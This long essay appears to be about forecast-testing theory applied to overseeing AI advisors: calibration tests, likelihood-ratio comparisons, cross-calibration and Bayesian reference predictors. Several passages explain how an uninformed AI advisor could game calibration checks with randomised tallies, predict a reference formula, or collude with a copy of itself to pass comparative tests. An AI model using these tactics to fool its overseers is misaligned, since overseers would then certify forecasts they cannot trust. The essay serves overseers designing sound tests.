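- The tester has to be willing to wait indefinitely. Olszewski and Sandroni's 2008 result implies that, for any deadline, an uninformed forecaster has a strategy that will probably survive until then.
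- The tester has to accept a weak guarantee. Every random strategy fails on a set of sequences that is large in a topological sense, but that set can still be very improbable. For any one probability law over the sequences, an uninformed forecaster can arrange to pass with a probability as close to 1 as it likes.

Olszewski and Sandroni acknowledge this last limitation. They do not claim that their test is likely to reject an uninformed expert, and they do not confidently recommend it.

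The first demand is a little less unrealistic for an AI advisor than for a human expert, because an overseer can run copies of the system on invented histories and record its forecasts. But an overseer with a deadline is still in the top row of the table, where these extra forecasts make no difference.

### When passing requires too much computation

The impossibility theorem puts no limit on the forecaster's computing power. Fortnow and Vohra (2009), in *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, showed that this matters, by constructing a test that is easy to run but very hard to cheat. Their 2006 version describes it in terms of factoring numbers:

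1. Read the sequence of outcomes as a number m in binary, followed by a list of its supposed prime factors. For example, the outcomes might spell out 91, 13, 7.
2. If the list is not the correct factorisation of m, pass the forecaster.
3. If the list is correct, find the probability that the forecaster gave to it once m was known. Pass the forecaster if this was at least ε, and fail it otherwise.

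An informed forecaster rarely fails. Each m has only one correct list, so it fails only if it gave that list a probability below ε and the list appeared anyway. An uninformed forecaster has a much harder task, because to be safe on every sequence it must give the correct factors of every m a probability of at least ε. Anyone with access to such a forecaster could factor a large number by drawing lists at random from its forecasts, and could expect to succeed after about 1/ε attempts.

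The hardness assumption is therefore that no probabilistic polynomial-time algorithm can factor composite numbers. A probabilistic algorithm may toss coins, and a polynomial-time algorithm has a running time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of digits. Fortnow and Vohra also describe a version in which the outcomes encode the product of two large random primes. This version requires factoring to be hard on average, not just in the worst case. A second test replaces factoring with PSPACE-hard problems, which are at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

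Neither test relies on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time, which AI systems refuted in October 2026. However, Rousseau (2026), in *Deterministic Factoring in Time $N^{o(1)}$*, used the counting method from that refutation to prove that a deterministic algorithm can find the smallest prime factor of N in N^o(1) steps, down from about N^(1/5). The new bound is subexponential in the number of digits, but not polynomial. Rumours of a polynomial-time algorithm circulated in November, but The Defiant's *Aaronson Qualifies Unverified AI Factoring Rumors* (2026) found no public confirmation. On 30 November, Recht (2026), in *Your Bank Account Remains Secure*, still counted factoring among the problems with no known efficient algorithm.

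The assumption behind the second test also stands. A polynomial-time algorithm for PSPACE-hard problems would also solve 3-SAT in polynomial time, and the new 3-SAT algorithm is much slower than that, with a running time of roughly exp(n/√log n) (Aaronson, 2026, *Archive for the ‘Complexity’ Category*).

Fortnow and Vohra infer that Sandroni's theorem has little relevance to testing practical forecasting algorithms, but this seems too optimistic. Their result shows that *some* tests are hard to cheat. Calibration is not one of them, since a coin and five tallies were enough to cheat on the rain forecasts. The factoring test is also useless for ordinary questions, because every forecaster passes unless the data contain the factors of a large number, and accident records are very unlikely to contain them.

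Their paper also shows more generally that, for any limit on a forecaster's running time, a tester with somewhat more time can construct a test that every forecaster within the limit will eventually fail on some law. But an overseer supervising a more capable AI advisor will often have less computing power than the advisor.

### What this means for an AI advisor

A good calibration plot is not evidence that an advisor knows anything about individual cases. A bad plot is evidence that the advisor doesn't know the true probabilities, because a forecaster who knew them would be unlikely to produce it. Foster and Vohra quote Philip Tetlock's summary of forecasts that pundits made between 1985 and 2005. Optimists gave a 65% probability to rosy scenarios that happened 15% of the time, and pessimists gave 70% to bleak ones that happened 12% of the time. These pundits could in principle have used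 a randomising strategy to look calibrated, but evidently they did not.

The theorems show that an uninformed forecaster could pass, but they give no reason to believe that a particular AI system is cheating. Sandroni and Shmaya note that the general results show that manipulating strategies exist without explaining how to construct them. The calibration strategy is an exception because it is simple and explicit, but an advisor would still have to be following it, or something like it, to pass without knowledge. A system trained to predict outcomes might instead be well calibrated because it has learned a great deal about the world.

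An overseer would struggle to tell a cheating advisor from an honest one by repeating the same question, because the cheating strategy only varies between neighbouring forecasts, and language models often give slightly different answers to the same question anyway. A better precaution is to withhold feedback. The strategy for the rain forecasts depends on knowing how earlier forecasts turned out, so an overseer could obtain each forecast from a fresh copy of the system that has no access to those results. However, an honest advisor would also lose whatever it could have learned from them.

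The example of the regulator's 1,000 plants already works this way, because the advisor has to submit all its forecasts before the year begins and cannot adjust them as accidents happen. If the overall accident rate jumped to 5%, a flat forecast of 1% would look badly miscalibrated. But in a normal year that flat forecast passes, so the regulator still needs to find out whether the advisor can forecast better than that.

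## Tests that compare two forecasters

Comparing two forecasters can defeat the strategies that let an uninformed forecaster pass a test alone, provided that one of the two is informed. *Comparative Testing of Experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) proves this for a likelihood-ratio test, which picks whichever forecaster gave more probability to what happened. The tester doesn't need to know the true probability law in advance or see forecasts for histories that did not occur, and can reach any desired precision in a fixed, finite time.

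### How the informed forecaster pulls ahead

Suppose an advisor gives each of ten events a 70% chance, the reference predictor gives each a 50% chance, and seven of the events happen. The likelihood ratio is

(0.7/0.5)⁷ × (0.3/0.5)³ ≈ 2.28

so the advisor wins. But ten outcomes are weak evidence. Even if 70% is the true chance, the advisor will be ahead after ten outcomes only 65% of the time, because it needs at least seven of the events to happen. After 100 outcomes it will be ahead about 98% of the time.

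To see why the informed forecaster wins eventually, turn the ratio upside down and divide the reference predictor's probability by the advisor's. If 70% is correct, each outcome multiplies this ratio by 0.5/0.7 with probability 0.7, and by 0.5/0.3 with probability 0.3. The average multiplier is

0.7 × (0.5/0.7) + 0.3 × (0.5/0.3) = 0.5 + 0.5 = 1

The true probabilities cancel, so the average would still be 1 if the forecast were something other than 50%. An uninformed forecaster therefore cannot make the ratio grow on average.

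The ratio can still move far from 1. The uninformed forecaster is like a gambler who stakes a fixed share of their money on one fair bet after another, and who has a tiny chance of becoming very rich but will almost certainly lose nearly everything. If 70 of 100 events happen, the ratio falls to about 1 in 3,700.

A supermartingale is a process whose expected next value is never above its current value. Al-Najjar and Weinstein use a theorem about supermartingales that Drew Fudenberg and David Levine published in 1992, in work on how players build reputations in repeated games. The theorem applies to a supermartingale that starts at 1, never goes below zero, and at every step has at least some minimum chance of changing by at least some minimum percentage. For any choice of those two minimums, a threshold above zero and a confidence level, there is a number K such that, with that confidence,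 the process stays below the threshold at every step after K. K depends only on these four values.

The likelihood ratio keeps moving as long as the two forecasts differ appreciably, so the theorem applies once we skip the questions on which they nearly agree. Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2019), in *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts*, state the consequence in a precise form. For any small ε there is a K such that, with probability at least 1 − ε, one of the following is true after any number of questions:

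- the two forecasts were within ε of each other on all but K questions
- the likelihood ratio settles above (1 − ε)/ε in the informed forecaster's favour, which is 19 to 1 if ε is 5%

The same K covers every possible law and every strategy that the uninformed forecaster might use.

According to Al-Najjar and Weinstein's abstract, the test can "always" identify the informed forecaster, but the first alternative is an exception. Suppose it rains with probability 80% every day. The informed forecaster knows this, while the uninformed one knows only that the daily chance is always 80% or always 20%. The uninformed forecaster starts by giving the two possibilities equal weight and updates daily. The probability it gives to any sequence of weather is the average of the probabilities under the two laws, so it is at least half of what the informed forecaster gave. The likelihood ratio in the informed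 forecaster's favor can therefore never exceed 2 to 1, however long the contest lasts. But the uninformed forecaster will soon forecast almost exactly 80%, so a tester who followed it by mistake would lose little.

The exception matters more for rare events, because "close" means close in percentage points. In the example of the 1,000 plants, the advisor and the reference predictor never differ by more than 0.8 percentage points. With ε at 5%, they count as close at every plant, so the theorem guarantees nothing. The regulator could choose a much smaller ε, but K would then have to be large enough for the pairs of forecasters that are hardest to tell apart. With forecasts of 51% and 50%, for example, it would take about 15,000 questions to reach 19 to 1 at the expected rate. The test does much better on the plants than the theorem guarantees, since the advisor's expected split of nine accidents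 and one gives 41 to 1 in a single year.

### Why the single-forecaster paradox disappears

The proof that an uninformed forecaster can pass alone relied on averaging. An opponent gains nothing by picking a law at random, because the forecaster can announce the average of the possible laws. This no longer holds when the forecaster is compared with a better-informed rival.

Suppose that each morning a coin toss sets the chance of rain to either 80% or 20%. For anyone who can't see the coin, the weather is the same as a sequence of fair coin tosses, and a forecast of 50% every day is exactly right. Now add a rival who sees the coin and forecasts 80% or 20% accordingly. Over 30 days, the rival should expect to lean the right way on 24 of them, which gives a likelihood ratio of

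(0.8/0.5)²⁴ × (0.2/0.5)⁶ ≈ 325

The 50% forecasts are as good as before, but they are no longer the best on offer.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein explain the paradox this way. With a single forecaster, a lottery over laws reduces to one law, so nature has no meaningful way to randomise. The reduction fails if someone in the contest knows which law the lottery picked. An uninformed forecaster can't catch up by studying the rival's record, because earlier coin tosses carry no information about the next one. Every uninformed strategy does badly on average against this lottery, so each must do badly against at least one of the laws in it.

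The uninformed forecaster must also commit to its forecast each day before it sees the rival's, because otherwise it could copy the rival and tie.

### From a verdict to a rank

Picking whoever is ahead can give a confident verdict on very little evidence. Suppose two forecasters disagree only about the first day. The informed one gives rain a 90% chance, and the uninformed one gives it 100%. Nine times in ten it rains that day, and the uninformed forecaster stays ahead from then on, by 1 to 0.9. Al-Najjar and Weinstein's test would pick it. Their theorem allows this because the forecasts were close on every day but one.

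Kavaler and Smorodinsky avoid the problem by giving each forecaster a rank between 0 and 1, with the two ranks adding up to 1. They ask for three properties:

- Anonymous: if the forecasters swap names, they swap ranks. Two forecasters who always agree therefore get 0.5 each.
- Error-free: judging by its own probabilities, neither forecaster should expect the test to end up strongly favouring the other. For any ε below one half, take any set of sequences on which a forecaster's final rank is below ε. The probability that it gave to this set must be at most ε/(1 − ε) times the probability that its rival gave.
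- Reasonable: if a forecaster gives an event enough more probability than its rival does, it must also see some chance that the event will happen and that the test will then favour it by a corresponding margin.

A test can meet some of these demands and fail others. A test that always gives both forecasters 0.5 is anonymous and error-free, but it is not reasonable because it never favours anyone. A test that picks whoever is ahead is anonymous and reasonable, but it is not error-free, as the example of the first rainy day shows.

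One rule with all three properties is very simple. If f is the probability that the first forecaster gave to everything that happened, and g is the probability that the second gave, the first forecaster's rank is

f/(f + g)

This is the likelihood ratio on a scale from 0 to 1. It is error-free because a rank below ε means that f is less than ε/(1 − ε) times g. An informed forecaster therefore has at most about a 5.3% chance of a rank below 0.05. In the first-day example, the informed forecaster's rank is 0.47 if it rains, so the test hardly distinguishes the two forecasters.

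For forecasts of 70% and 50% on ten events, the ranks are:

| Events that happened | Likelihood ratio | Rank of the 70% forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| 6 | 0.98 | 0.49 |
| 7 | 2.28 | 0.69 |
| 8 | 5.31 | 0.84 |
| 9 | 12.4 | 0.93 |

Seven of the ten events happened, exactly as the 70% forecaster predicted, but its rank is only 0.69. The low rank is justified, because at least seven events would happen 17% of the time even if the true chance were 50%.

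Kavaler and Smorodinsky prove that the rule is essentially unique. Any other anonymous and reasonable test can't be error-free if some forecaster thinks it might end up with different ranks from f/(f + g). However, the properties only constrain the ranks that a test settles on in the long run. Two tests could disagree about the first million outcomes and both satisfy them, so the theorem doesn't single out 0.69 as the right rank after ten outcomes. A better argument for that number is Bayesian. If exactly one of the forecasters is right, and each was equally likely to be right beforehand, then 0.69 is the probability that the 70% forecaster is right.

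A better test would always settle on the informed forecaster. Kavaler and Smorodinsky call such a test ideal and show that none exists. The reason can be seen with two forecasters who disagree only about the first day, when one gives rain a 50% chance and the other 60%. If the first forecaster were right, an ideal test would be certain to pick it, so the sequences on which the test did anything else would have zero probability. But any set of sequences with zero probability under the first forecaster's law also has zero probability under the second's. The test would therefore also pick the first forecaster if the second were right, so it could not be ideal.

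An ideal test exists if the tester can restrict the permitted set so that, for any two laws in it, some set of sequences is certain under one law and has zero probability under the other. One example is the set of laws that each give every event the same fixed chance, because the long-run frequency identifies the true law.

An overseer has most reason to question the anonymity property. Kavaler and Smorodinsky contrast their symmetrical approach with standard hypothesis testing, which treats one hypothesis as the status quo. An overseer with a trusted reference predictor and an unproven advisor is closer to the standard situation. The overseer could still use the likelihood ratio, but require it to favor the advisor by at least 19 to 1 before certifying the advisor. If the reference predictor is informed, the expected value of the advisor's ratio is at most 1, so the chance that the ratio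 is 19 or more on a date fixed in advance is at most 1 in 19.

### Checking frequencies for each pair of forecasts

Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, extend the calibration test instead. Their cross-calibration test works as follows:

1. Divide the probabilities from 0 to 1 into equal intervals, such as 0–10%, 10–20% and so on.
2. Before each outcome, every forecaster announces an interval at the same time as the others.
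3. Sort the outcomes by the combination of intervals that the forecasters announced.
4. For every combination that keeps recurring, check how often the event happened. A forecaster passes if this frequency always settles within the interval it announced.

In Feinberg and Stewart's example, one forecaster gives a 40% chance that unemployment will rise, and another gives 30%. Across the periods in which they make this pair of forecasts, unemployment can't rise both 40% and 30% of the time, so if they keep disagreeing this way, at least one has to fail the test.

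This catches the forecaster who said 50% every day while a rival could see the coin. A typical record over 200 days would be:

| Uninformed forecast | Informed forecast | Days | Wet days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 100 | 80 |
| 50% | 20% | 100 | 20 |
| 50% | either | 200 | 100 |

The bottom row shows that the uninformed forecaster is perfectly calibrated when tested alone. The rows above show that it misses a difference between the two groups of days, since it rained on 80% of the days in one group and 20% in the other. A test for added information makes the same comparison.

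An informed forecaster is certain to pass in the long run, whatever the others do. Feinberg and Stewart also prove that when an informed forecaster takes part, an uninformed one fails with probability one, whatever strategy it uses, for all but a "category one" (topologically small) set of probability laws.

For example, suppose an uninformed forecaster always announces 40–50%. It can pass alongside an informed rival only if their intervals eventually always match or touch, so the true daily chance must stay between 30% and 60% from some date onwards. For any such law and any date, another law gives the same probabilities up to that date and then leaves the range for good. No finite record could therefore show that the uninformed forecaster can pass against the true law. A category one set is small in roughly this sense. More exactly, it consists of countably many pieces, and no finite amount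 of information about a law's probabilities can guarantee that the law belongs to any given piece.

"Small" here does not mean "unlikely". If the weather behaves like a fair coin, the true law is in the small set and the uninformed forecaster is safe. Feinberg and Stewart defend the definition by arguing that there is no natural way to spread probability evenly over all possible laws, and so no obvious alternative measure of size.

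Cross-calibration protects the tester from uninformed forecasters under more laws than the likelihood ratio does. For the likelihood ratio, Al-Najjar and Weinstein guarantee only that every uninformed strategy has some law under which it will probably lose, whereas Feinberg and Stewart's result for cross-calibration covers most laws in the topological sense. But cross-calibration, unlike the likelihood ratio, has no uniform time limit. An uninformed forecaster that is going to fail will, with high probability, do so in finite time, but the time can depend on its strategy and on the law.

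Cross-calibration also ignores isolated mistakes. In their earlier paper, Kavaler and Smorodinsky use it to compare two forecasters. Their test favours a forecaster that passes when its rival fails, and is otherwise inconclusive. They find that this comparison is anonymous and error-free but not reasonable. For example, one forecaster might rule out rain on the first day while its rival is certain of rain, and the two might agree from then on. The first day's weather proves one of them wrong, but cross-calibration treats them alike because it only counts combinations that keep recurring. The likelihood ratio would rule out the mistaken forecaster immediately.

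Choosing the intervals is also difficult. Ten intervals for each of the two forecasters already give 100 combinations to check, yet the forecasts of 0.2%, 1% and 1.8% for the plants all fall into the lowest interval. The regulator would need hundreds of intervals to separate them clearly.

### When neither forecaster is informed

The guarantees so far assume that one forecaster has the true probabilities. A reference predictor usually doesn't. For example, the flat forecast of 1% for every plant is a convenient summary of past accidents, but nobody believes that every plant has the same risk. If the advisor doesn't have the true probabilities either, the test ranks two forecasters that are both wrong.

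Kavaler and Smorodinsky accept this because they set out only to compare forecasters, not to establish whether either is correct. In their example, a fair coin decides whether it rains each day, one forecaster always gives rain a 60% chance and the other always gives it 10%. They think a comparison should come to favour the first forecaster, and the likelihood ratio does so quickly. If it rains on five of ten days, the ratio is about 135 to 1 and the first forecaster's rank is 0.993. The rank can't be read here as the Bayesian probability that the first forecaster is right, because that probability is zero.

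The limit on false certificates also fails. Suppose the overseer's reference predictor is the one that always says 10%, and an advisor that knows nothing says 60% every day. The advisor reaches 19 to 1 if it rains on at least five of the ten days, which happens 62% of the time. If the reference predictor had been right, the chance of this would have been at most 5.3%.

Barreras and Riascos (2019), in *Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts*, object to the assumption that the tester knows an informed forecaster is present. They propose a contract that works even with a single outcome. The forecaster receives its rival's Brier penalty minus its own, plus a small bonus. An informed forecaster can expect at least the bonus, because no rival has a better expected score. An uninformed forecaster that considers 20% and 80% equally plausible could say 50%, but if its rival then turned out to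 know the truth, it would expect to lose 0.09. With a bonus of 0.05, a forecaster that judges offers by their worst case will therefore turn the contract down. (The bonus has to be below 0.09 in this example. The formula in the paper's proof gives 0.18, which is high enough for the uninformed forecaster to accept.)

The contract still depends on the uninformed forecaster fearing that its rival knows the truth. An advisor compared with a formula has no reason to fear this. If it knows that the formula will forecast 50%, it can forecast 50% too and be certain to collect the bonus. Barreras and Riascos acknowledge that uninformed forecasters with identical forecasts can always secure a payment.

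A more modest goal is to ensure that listening to a forecaster does no harm. Kavaler and Smorodinsky describe a scheme by Federico Echenique and Eran Shmaya for a decision maker who starts with a belief and hears an alternative from a forecaster. The scheme also uses the likelihood ratio, and it recommends the alternative only when adopting it will not lower the decision maker's payoff. It treats the existing belief and the alternative differently, which suits an overseer who already has a reference predictor, but it doesn't establish that the forecaster knows the truth.

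If a test gives each forecaster its own pass or fail, two uninformed forecasters might both pass. Sandroni and Olszewski (2009) showed in *Manipulability of Comparative Tests* that this problem is general. According to Barreras and Riascos's summary, two uninformed forecasters can independently pass a comparative test even if the tester has infinitely many outcomes. The result has to assume something about how the test treats informed forecasters, as does the single-forecaster theorem it extends, because nobody can pass a test that fails everyone.

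Feinberg and Stewart show what a tester can gain by occasionally failing an informed forecaster. Their strict cross-calibration test uses intervals that do not share endpoints, so a frequency of exactly 10% belongs to the interval that starts at 10%, not the one below. If the true chance of rain is always slightly below 10% but approaches it quickly, an informed forecaster will always announce the lower interval. The long-run frequency will be exactly 10%, so the forecaster will fail.

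However many uninformed forecasters take the test, at most one can pass, except on a category one (topologically small) set of outcome sequences. When the intervals share no endpoints, two forecasters can both pass only if they eventually always announce the same interval. If they randomise independently, they can't keep agreeing unless they effectively stop randomising and follow a predictable path. A predictable forecaster is calibrated only on a small set of sequences, for the same reason that an opponent who chooses the outcomes can defeat any fixed rule.

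This result requires that the forecasters cannot coordinate their random choices. If they can, they can act as one forecaster and pass together. An overseer who used a second AI system as the reference predictor would have to take this seriously, because two copies of one model might produce matching forecasts without communicating. (A debate between two AI systems raises a similar concern about collusion.)

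A second limitation affects even a simple formula. Feinberg and Stewart point out that a single uninformed forecaster can almost surely pass if it knows the other forecasters' strategies. The test then becomes an elaborate version of the single-forecaster calibration test, which Ehud Lehrer showed in 2001 that an uninformed forecaster can pass. An overseer chooses a reference predictor partly because it is easy to understand, so a capable advisor will often be able to predict its forecasts. The advisor could then keep a separate set of tallies for each of those forecasts and use the coin-tossing strategy within each set.

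The reference predictor's flat 1% forecast is the extreme case because it never changes. Sorting the plants by both forecasts is then the same as sorting by the advisor's alone, so cross-calibration is no harder for the advisor to pass than ordinary calibration. The likelihood ratio test is harder to pass, because the advisor has to give more probability to what happened than the flat forecast did. How much knowledge that takes depends on how good the flat forecast is.

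## Building a reference predictor that ignorance cannot beat

An advisor that knows nothing can pass a badly designed test. Pomatto describes a test that the advisor passes whenever it gave a higher probability to what happened than the reference predictor did. For example, if the questions are three coin flips and the reference predictor gives heads a 50% chance each time, each of the eight possible sequences has a probability of 1/8. An uninformed advisor can pick one sequence at random, give it a probability of zero, and give 1/7 to each of the other seven. It fails only if the flips produce the sequence it ruled out, so it passes with probability 7/8 however the coins fall. With ten flips, the same strategy passes with probability 1,023/1,024.

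If the forecaster ruled out three heads in a row, it would give heads a 3/7 chance on the first flip, 1/3 on the second if the first was heads, and zero on the third if the first two were heads. Once a tail appeared, it would be ahead and would give heads a 50% chance from then on. A gambler who doubles the stake after each loss does the same thing, nearly always winning a little and occasionally losing everything.

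### Demanding a bigger lead

The forecaster's winning likelihood ratio is only (1/7)/(1/8) = 8/7, so the obvious fix is to require a much larger one, such as 20. If the reference predictor is correct, the advisor's likelihood ratio averages at most 1, so by Markov's inequality the probability of a false certificate is at most 1/20, or 5%, at least when the number of questions is fixed in advance. Randomising doesn't help the advisor, because the bound holds for every probability distribution it might announce.

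An uninformed forecaster can get very close to this limit. With ten flips, it could choose 51 of the 1,024 possible histories and give each a probability of 1/51. If the coin is fair, one of the 51 comes up 4.98% of the time, and the forecaster's ratio is then 1,024/51, or just over 20. Nobody can reach the threshold with fewer than five flips, because even a forecaster who knew all the results in advance would have a ratio of only 16 after four.

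The 5% limit assumes that the reference predictor is correct. If the true risk is 2% at every plant, an advisor that assigns 2% to every plant reaches 20 to 1 against the flat 1% formula whenever there are at least 19 accidents. That happens in about 62% of years, even though the advisor cannot distinguish between plants.

The regulator can prevent this by correcting the formula first. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) studies how much anyone could gain by relabelling a predictor's forecasts, such as by replacing every "1%" with "2%". If any relabelling is allowed, no finite amount of data is enough to estimate the possible gain. The problem becomes manageable if the relabelling must keep the forecasts in order, so that a higher forecast never becomes the lower one. A standard algorithm, Pool Adjacent Violators, then finds a single relabelling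 that does about as well as the best order-preserving one under every proper scoring rule.

For example, suppose the formula sorts 4,000 past cases into four equal groups:

| Formula's forecast | Accidents per 1,000 plants | Corrected forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 12 | 1% |
| 1% | 8 | 1% |
| 2% | 30 | 3% |
| 4% | 50 | 5% |

The first two groups are in the wrong order, since the one with the lower forecast had more accidents. The algorithm merges them and uses their joint rate, 20 accidents in 2,000 cases. If the same rates continue, an advisor can no longer beat the formula merely by correcting its underestimates. The regulator should base the correction on outcomes from earlier years, not on those it will use to test the advisor.

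The way the overseer sets up the comparison can also create false certificates. *When a High Score Is an Illusion* (Ni, Medda and Okhrati, 2026) examines scores based on ranks, such as whether products forecast to sell more than others actually do. Ranking both the forecast and the sales against the same products can make a useless forecast look skilful, because those products' quirks can push both ranks in the same direction. In an experiment on 1,000 panels with no skill to find, reusing the comparison items produced 402 false findings of skill, while using distinct ones produced 41.

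### Limiting what the advisor may claim

Correcting the formula removes known biases, but the overseer may not know which formula to start from. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (2026) notes that informed and uninformed experts become distinguishable if the tester slightly relaxes the requirements or makes assumptions about the structure of the process. Pomatto takes the second route. The tester chooses a permitted set of laws and rejects any forecaster who announces a law outside it. The set is testable if, for any error rate ε, there is a test that ends in finite time and has two properties:

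- If the true law is in the set, an informed forecaster passes with probability at least 1 − ε.
- For every strategy an uninformed forecaster might use, there is a law in the set under which it passes with probability at most ε.

Whether such a test exists depends on the total variation distance between laws, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two laws give to the same event. For a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, the distance is 0.20 after one flip, 0.48 after ten and 0.96 after 100. At a distance of 1, some event is certain under one law and has zero probability under the other.

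Pomatto proves that a permitted set is testable exactly when, for any distance below 1, some mixture of the set's laws is at least that far from every law in the set. A Bayesian who is unsure which law is true forecasts with a mixture of them. The condition therefore requires that a suitably uncertain Bayesian make forecasts that look like none of the permitted laws.

The tester can use these Bayesian forecasts as the reference predictor. Let Q be the mixture. The advisor passes if its announced law P gave the outcomes more probability than Q did. Suppose P and Q are at least 1 − ε apart. If P generated the outcomes, the advisor passes with probability at least 1 − ε, so an informed forecaster usually passes. If Q generated them, that probability is at most ε, so every permitted announcement would probably fail, and so would any random choice among them. Because Q is an average of permitted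 laws, a strategy that probably fails under Q must also probably fail under at least one of them.

The trick with the three coin flips fails here because the forecaster can't announce the law it needs. That law gives one history zero probability and spreads the rest evenly, so it is only 1/8 away from the reference predictor, or 1/1,024 away with ten flips. The tester would reject a law that close before the first flip.

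A permitted set can be too small to be testable. If it contains only two laws, an uninformed forecaster who picks one at random is right half the time. With 20 laws that are easy to distinguish using the data, a random guess is right one time in 20.

The set of permitted laws can also be too large. The set of all coins with a fixed bias is testable. But if the tester adds every mixture of such coins, the Bayesian reference predictor itself becomes a permitted law, and an uninformed forecaster can announce it. No test that ends in finite time can then keep both error rates low. The same averaging argument shows that single-forecaster tests fail when any law is allowed.

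Olszewski and Sandroni build a different reference predictor for each law that an advisor might announce, so they don't have to restrict the laws, but their tester needs the whole law in advance. Pomatto's test with a fixed deadline needs only the forecasts the advisor actually makes.

### A reference predictor that learns

Pomatto's first example of a testable set is the Markov processes, in which the chance of each outcome depends only on the previous outcome. Suppose the chance of rain tomorrow depends only on whether it rains today. The Bayesian reference predictor starts by treating every chance from 0 to 100% as equally likely, separately for wet days and dry days. If k of the n wet days so far were followed by rain, its forecast after another wet day is

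(k + 1)/(n + 2)

It uses the same formula after dry days. At first it says 50%, and it moves towards the true chances as data accumulate.

Suppose the true chance of rain is 80% after a wet day and 20% after a dry day. Consider 60 forecasts, half of them made on wet days and half on dry days, with outcomes that match these chances exactly. The reference predictor's forecasts will have reached 25/32 (78%) after a wet day and 7/32 (22%) after a dry one. The likelihood ratios for three advisors that each announce a Markov law at the start are:

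| Advisor's forecasts after wet and dry days | Ratio after 60 forecasts | Ratio after 600 forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% (correct) | 31 to 1 | 300 to 1 |
| 70% and 30% | 6.6 to 1 | 1 to 17,000 |
| 50% and 50% | 1 to 3,400 | below 1 to 10⁴⁷ |

The advisor that guessed 70% and 30% is ahead for a while, because the reference predictor's early forecasts are less accurate while it is still learning the two chances. The advisor falls behind once the reference predictor's estimates are better than its guess. An uninformed forecaster would have to guess both chances exactly to stay ahead forever, and under the prior, any exact guess has zero probability of being correct.

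A reference predictor that always said 50% would be much easier to beat. After 60 forecasts, the correct advisor would have a ratio of about 105,000 to 1 against it, but even a forecaster who knew nothing about the weather and just kept the two tallies would have a ratio of 3,400 to 1. The learning reference predictor already includes what anyone could work out from the record, so an advisor needs more than the record to beat it.

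As a result, the informed forecaster's lead over the learning reference predictor grows slowly. In this example, it grows roughly in proportion to the number of forecasts, whereas the lead over a constant 50% forecast would grow exponentially. The formal guarantee can take even longer. A 5% error rate requires the reference predictor to be 0.95 away from a fair coin, which takes roughly 4,000 flips for a single coin of unknown bias and a uniform prior.

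A cleverer test could not avoid this kind of drawback entirely. Pomatto proves that, for any given number of outcomes and any required chance of passing informed forecasters, some likelihood-ratio test against a Bayesian reference predictor is the hardest to manipulate, meaning that it minimises the probability of passing that an uninformed forecaster can guarantee whatever the true law. The proof adapts the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which shows that the likelihood ratio gives the best test between two fixed hypotheses. The reference predictor's prior may not be uniform, and the ratio needed to pass can depend on the law that the advisor announces.

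These guarantees concern the worst case, and an uninformed forecaster might still guess correctly. If the advisor has heard that a coin lands heads about 60% of the time, the worst case over all possible coins may not deter it. Pomatto therefore also considers forecasters who worry only about laws close to their best guess. The test for coins with a uniform prior still deters them, because for any strategy and any range around the best guess, however narrow, some coin in that range would make the strategy fail.

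### Only advisors who disagree can pass

Pomatto shows that permitting only laws close to a formula the overseer trusts can't work if "close" means that no permitted law is expected to beat the formula by more than a fixed amount in log-likelihood over the whole record. The Bayesian's mixture then stays close to the formula too, so it can't be far from every permitted law. If the fixed amount is the logarithm of 2, no test can bring both error rates below about 15%.

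The overseer can instead choose *any* reference predictor and permit only laws more than 1 − ε away from it. No uninformed forecaster can then guarantee itself more than an ε chance of passing. Pomatto also shows that no set containing one of these sets of permitted laws is testable at every error rate, so they are as large as possible in this respect. This reduces the danger of excluding an informed forecaster by choosing too narrow a set, but the restriction still excludes those who mostly agree with the reference predictor.

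The regulator could use the flat 1% forecast as the reference predictor, with ε at 5%. The advisor that assigns 1.8% to half the plants and 0.2% to the other half is about 0.85 away from it over one year, so it is not eligible. Over two years the distance is about 0.96, and the advisor becomes eligible. (This assumes that accidents are independent and that the rates don't change.) An advisor that correctly assigns 1.2% and 0.8% is only about 0.25 away over one year. It would need nearly 40 years of data to be eligible, although its forecasts would help the regulator decide where to send inspectors.

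Stewart (2009), in *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing*, reaches a similar conclusion from a different starting point. Pomatto starts with a permitted set and derives a prior from it, but Stewart's tester already has a prior and uses their own Bayesian forecasts as the reference predictor. The advisor has to meet two conditions:

- The likelihood ratio eventually stays above 1 in the advisor's favour.
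- The squared differences between the advisor's forecasts and the tester's add up to infinity.

Without the requirement to keep disagreeing, an advisor that won a lucky bet on the first day could protect its lead by copying all the tester's later forecasts.

Stewart proves that, if the tester's prior correctly describes how nature picks the law, an uninformed forecaster passes with probability zero, even if it knows the prior. An informed forecaster passes unless the tester learns the true probabilities too quickly. For example, an informed forecaster fails if the tester knows that the chance of rain is either 80% every day or 20% every day, because the tester soon works out which it is and the two sets of forecasts converge.

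Failing this forecaster does little harm, because the tester no longer needs the advice. Stewart argues that only an extremely cautious tester would insist on passing informed forecasters under every possible law. The set of laws under which they might fail is also topologically small, whichever prior the tester holds.

Slower learning does not cause a failure. If a coin has an unknown bias, the tester's forecast after n heads in t flips is (n + 1)/(t + 2), which approaches the truth so gradually that the squared differences have no finite total. But that total grows slowly. For a fair coin, its expected value is about 1.3 after 1,000 flips and only 3.0 after a million. No finite record can show that the total will keep growing or that the likelihood ratio will stay above 1. The test is therefore better for deciding which advisors are worth certifying than for certifying them. It also depends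 on the tester's prior, so an overseer with a badly mistaken prior has the same problem as the regulator whose formula gives 1% when the risk is 2%.

### Beating a whole class of simple rules

Even a well-calibrated formula may leave out something obvious. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 plants are old and have a 2% risk, while the other 700 have a risk of about 0.57%. The flat 1% forecast has the right average, but an advisor could beat it just by looking up each plant's age. If the overseer wants a certificate to show that the advisor knows more than this, the reference predictor should be at least as good as every simple rule the overseer could have used.

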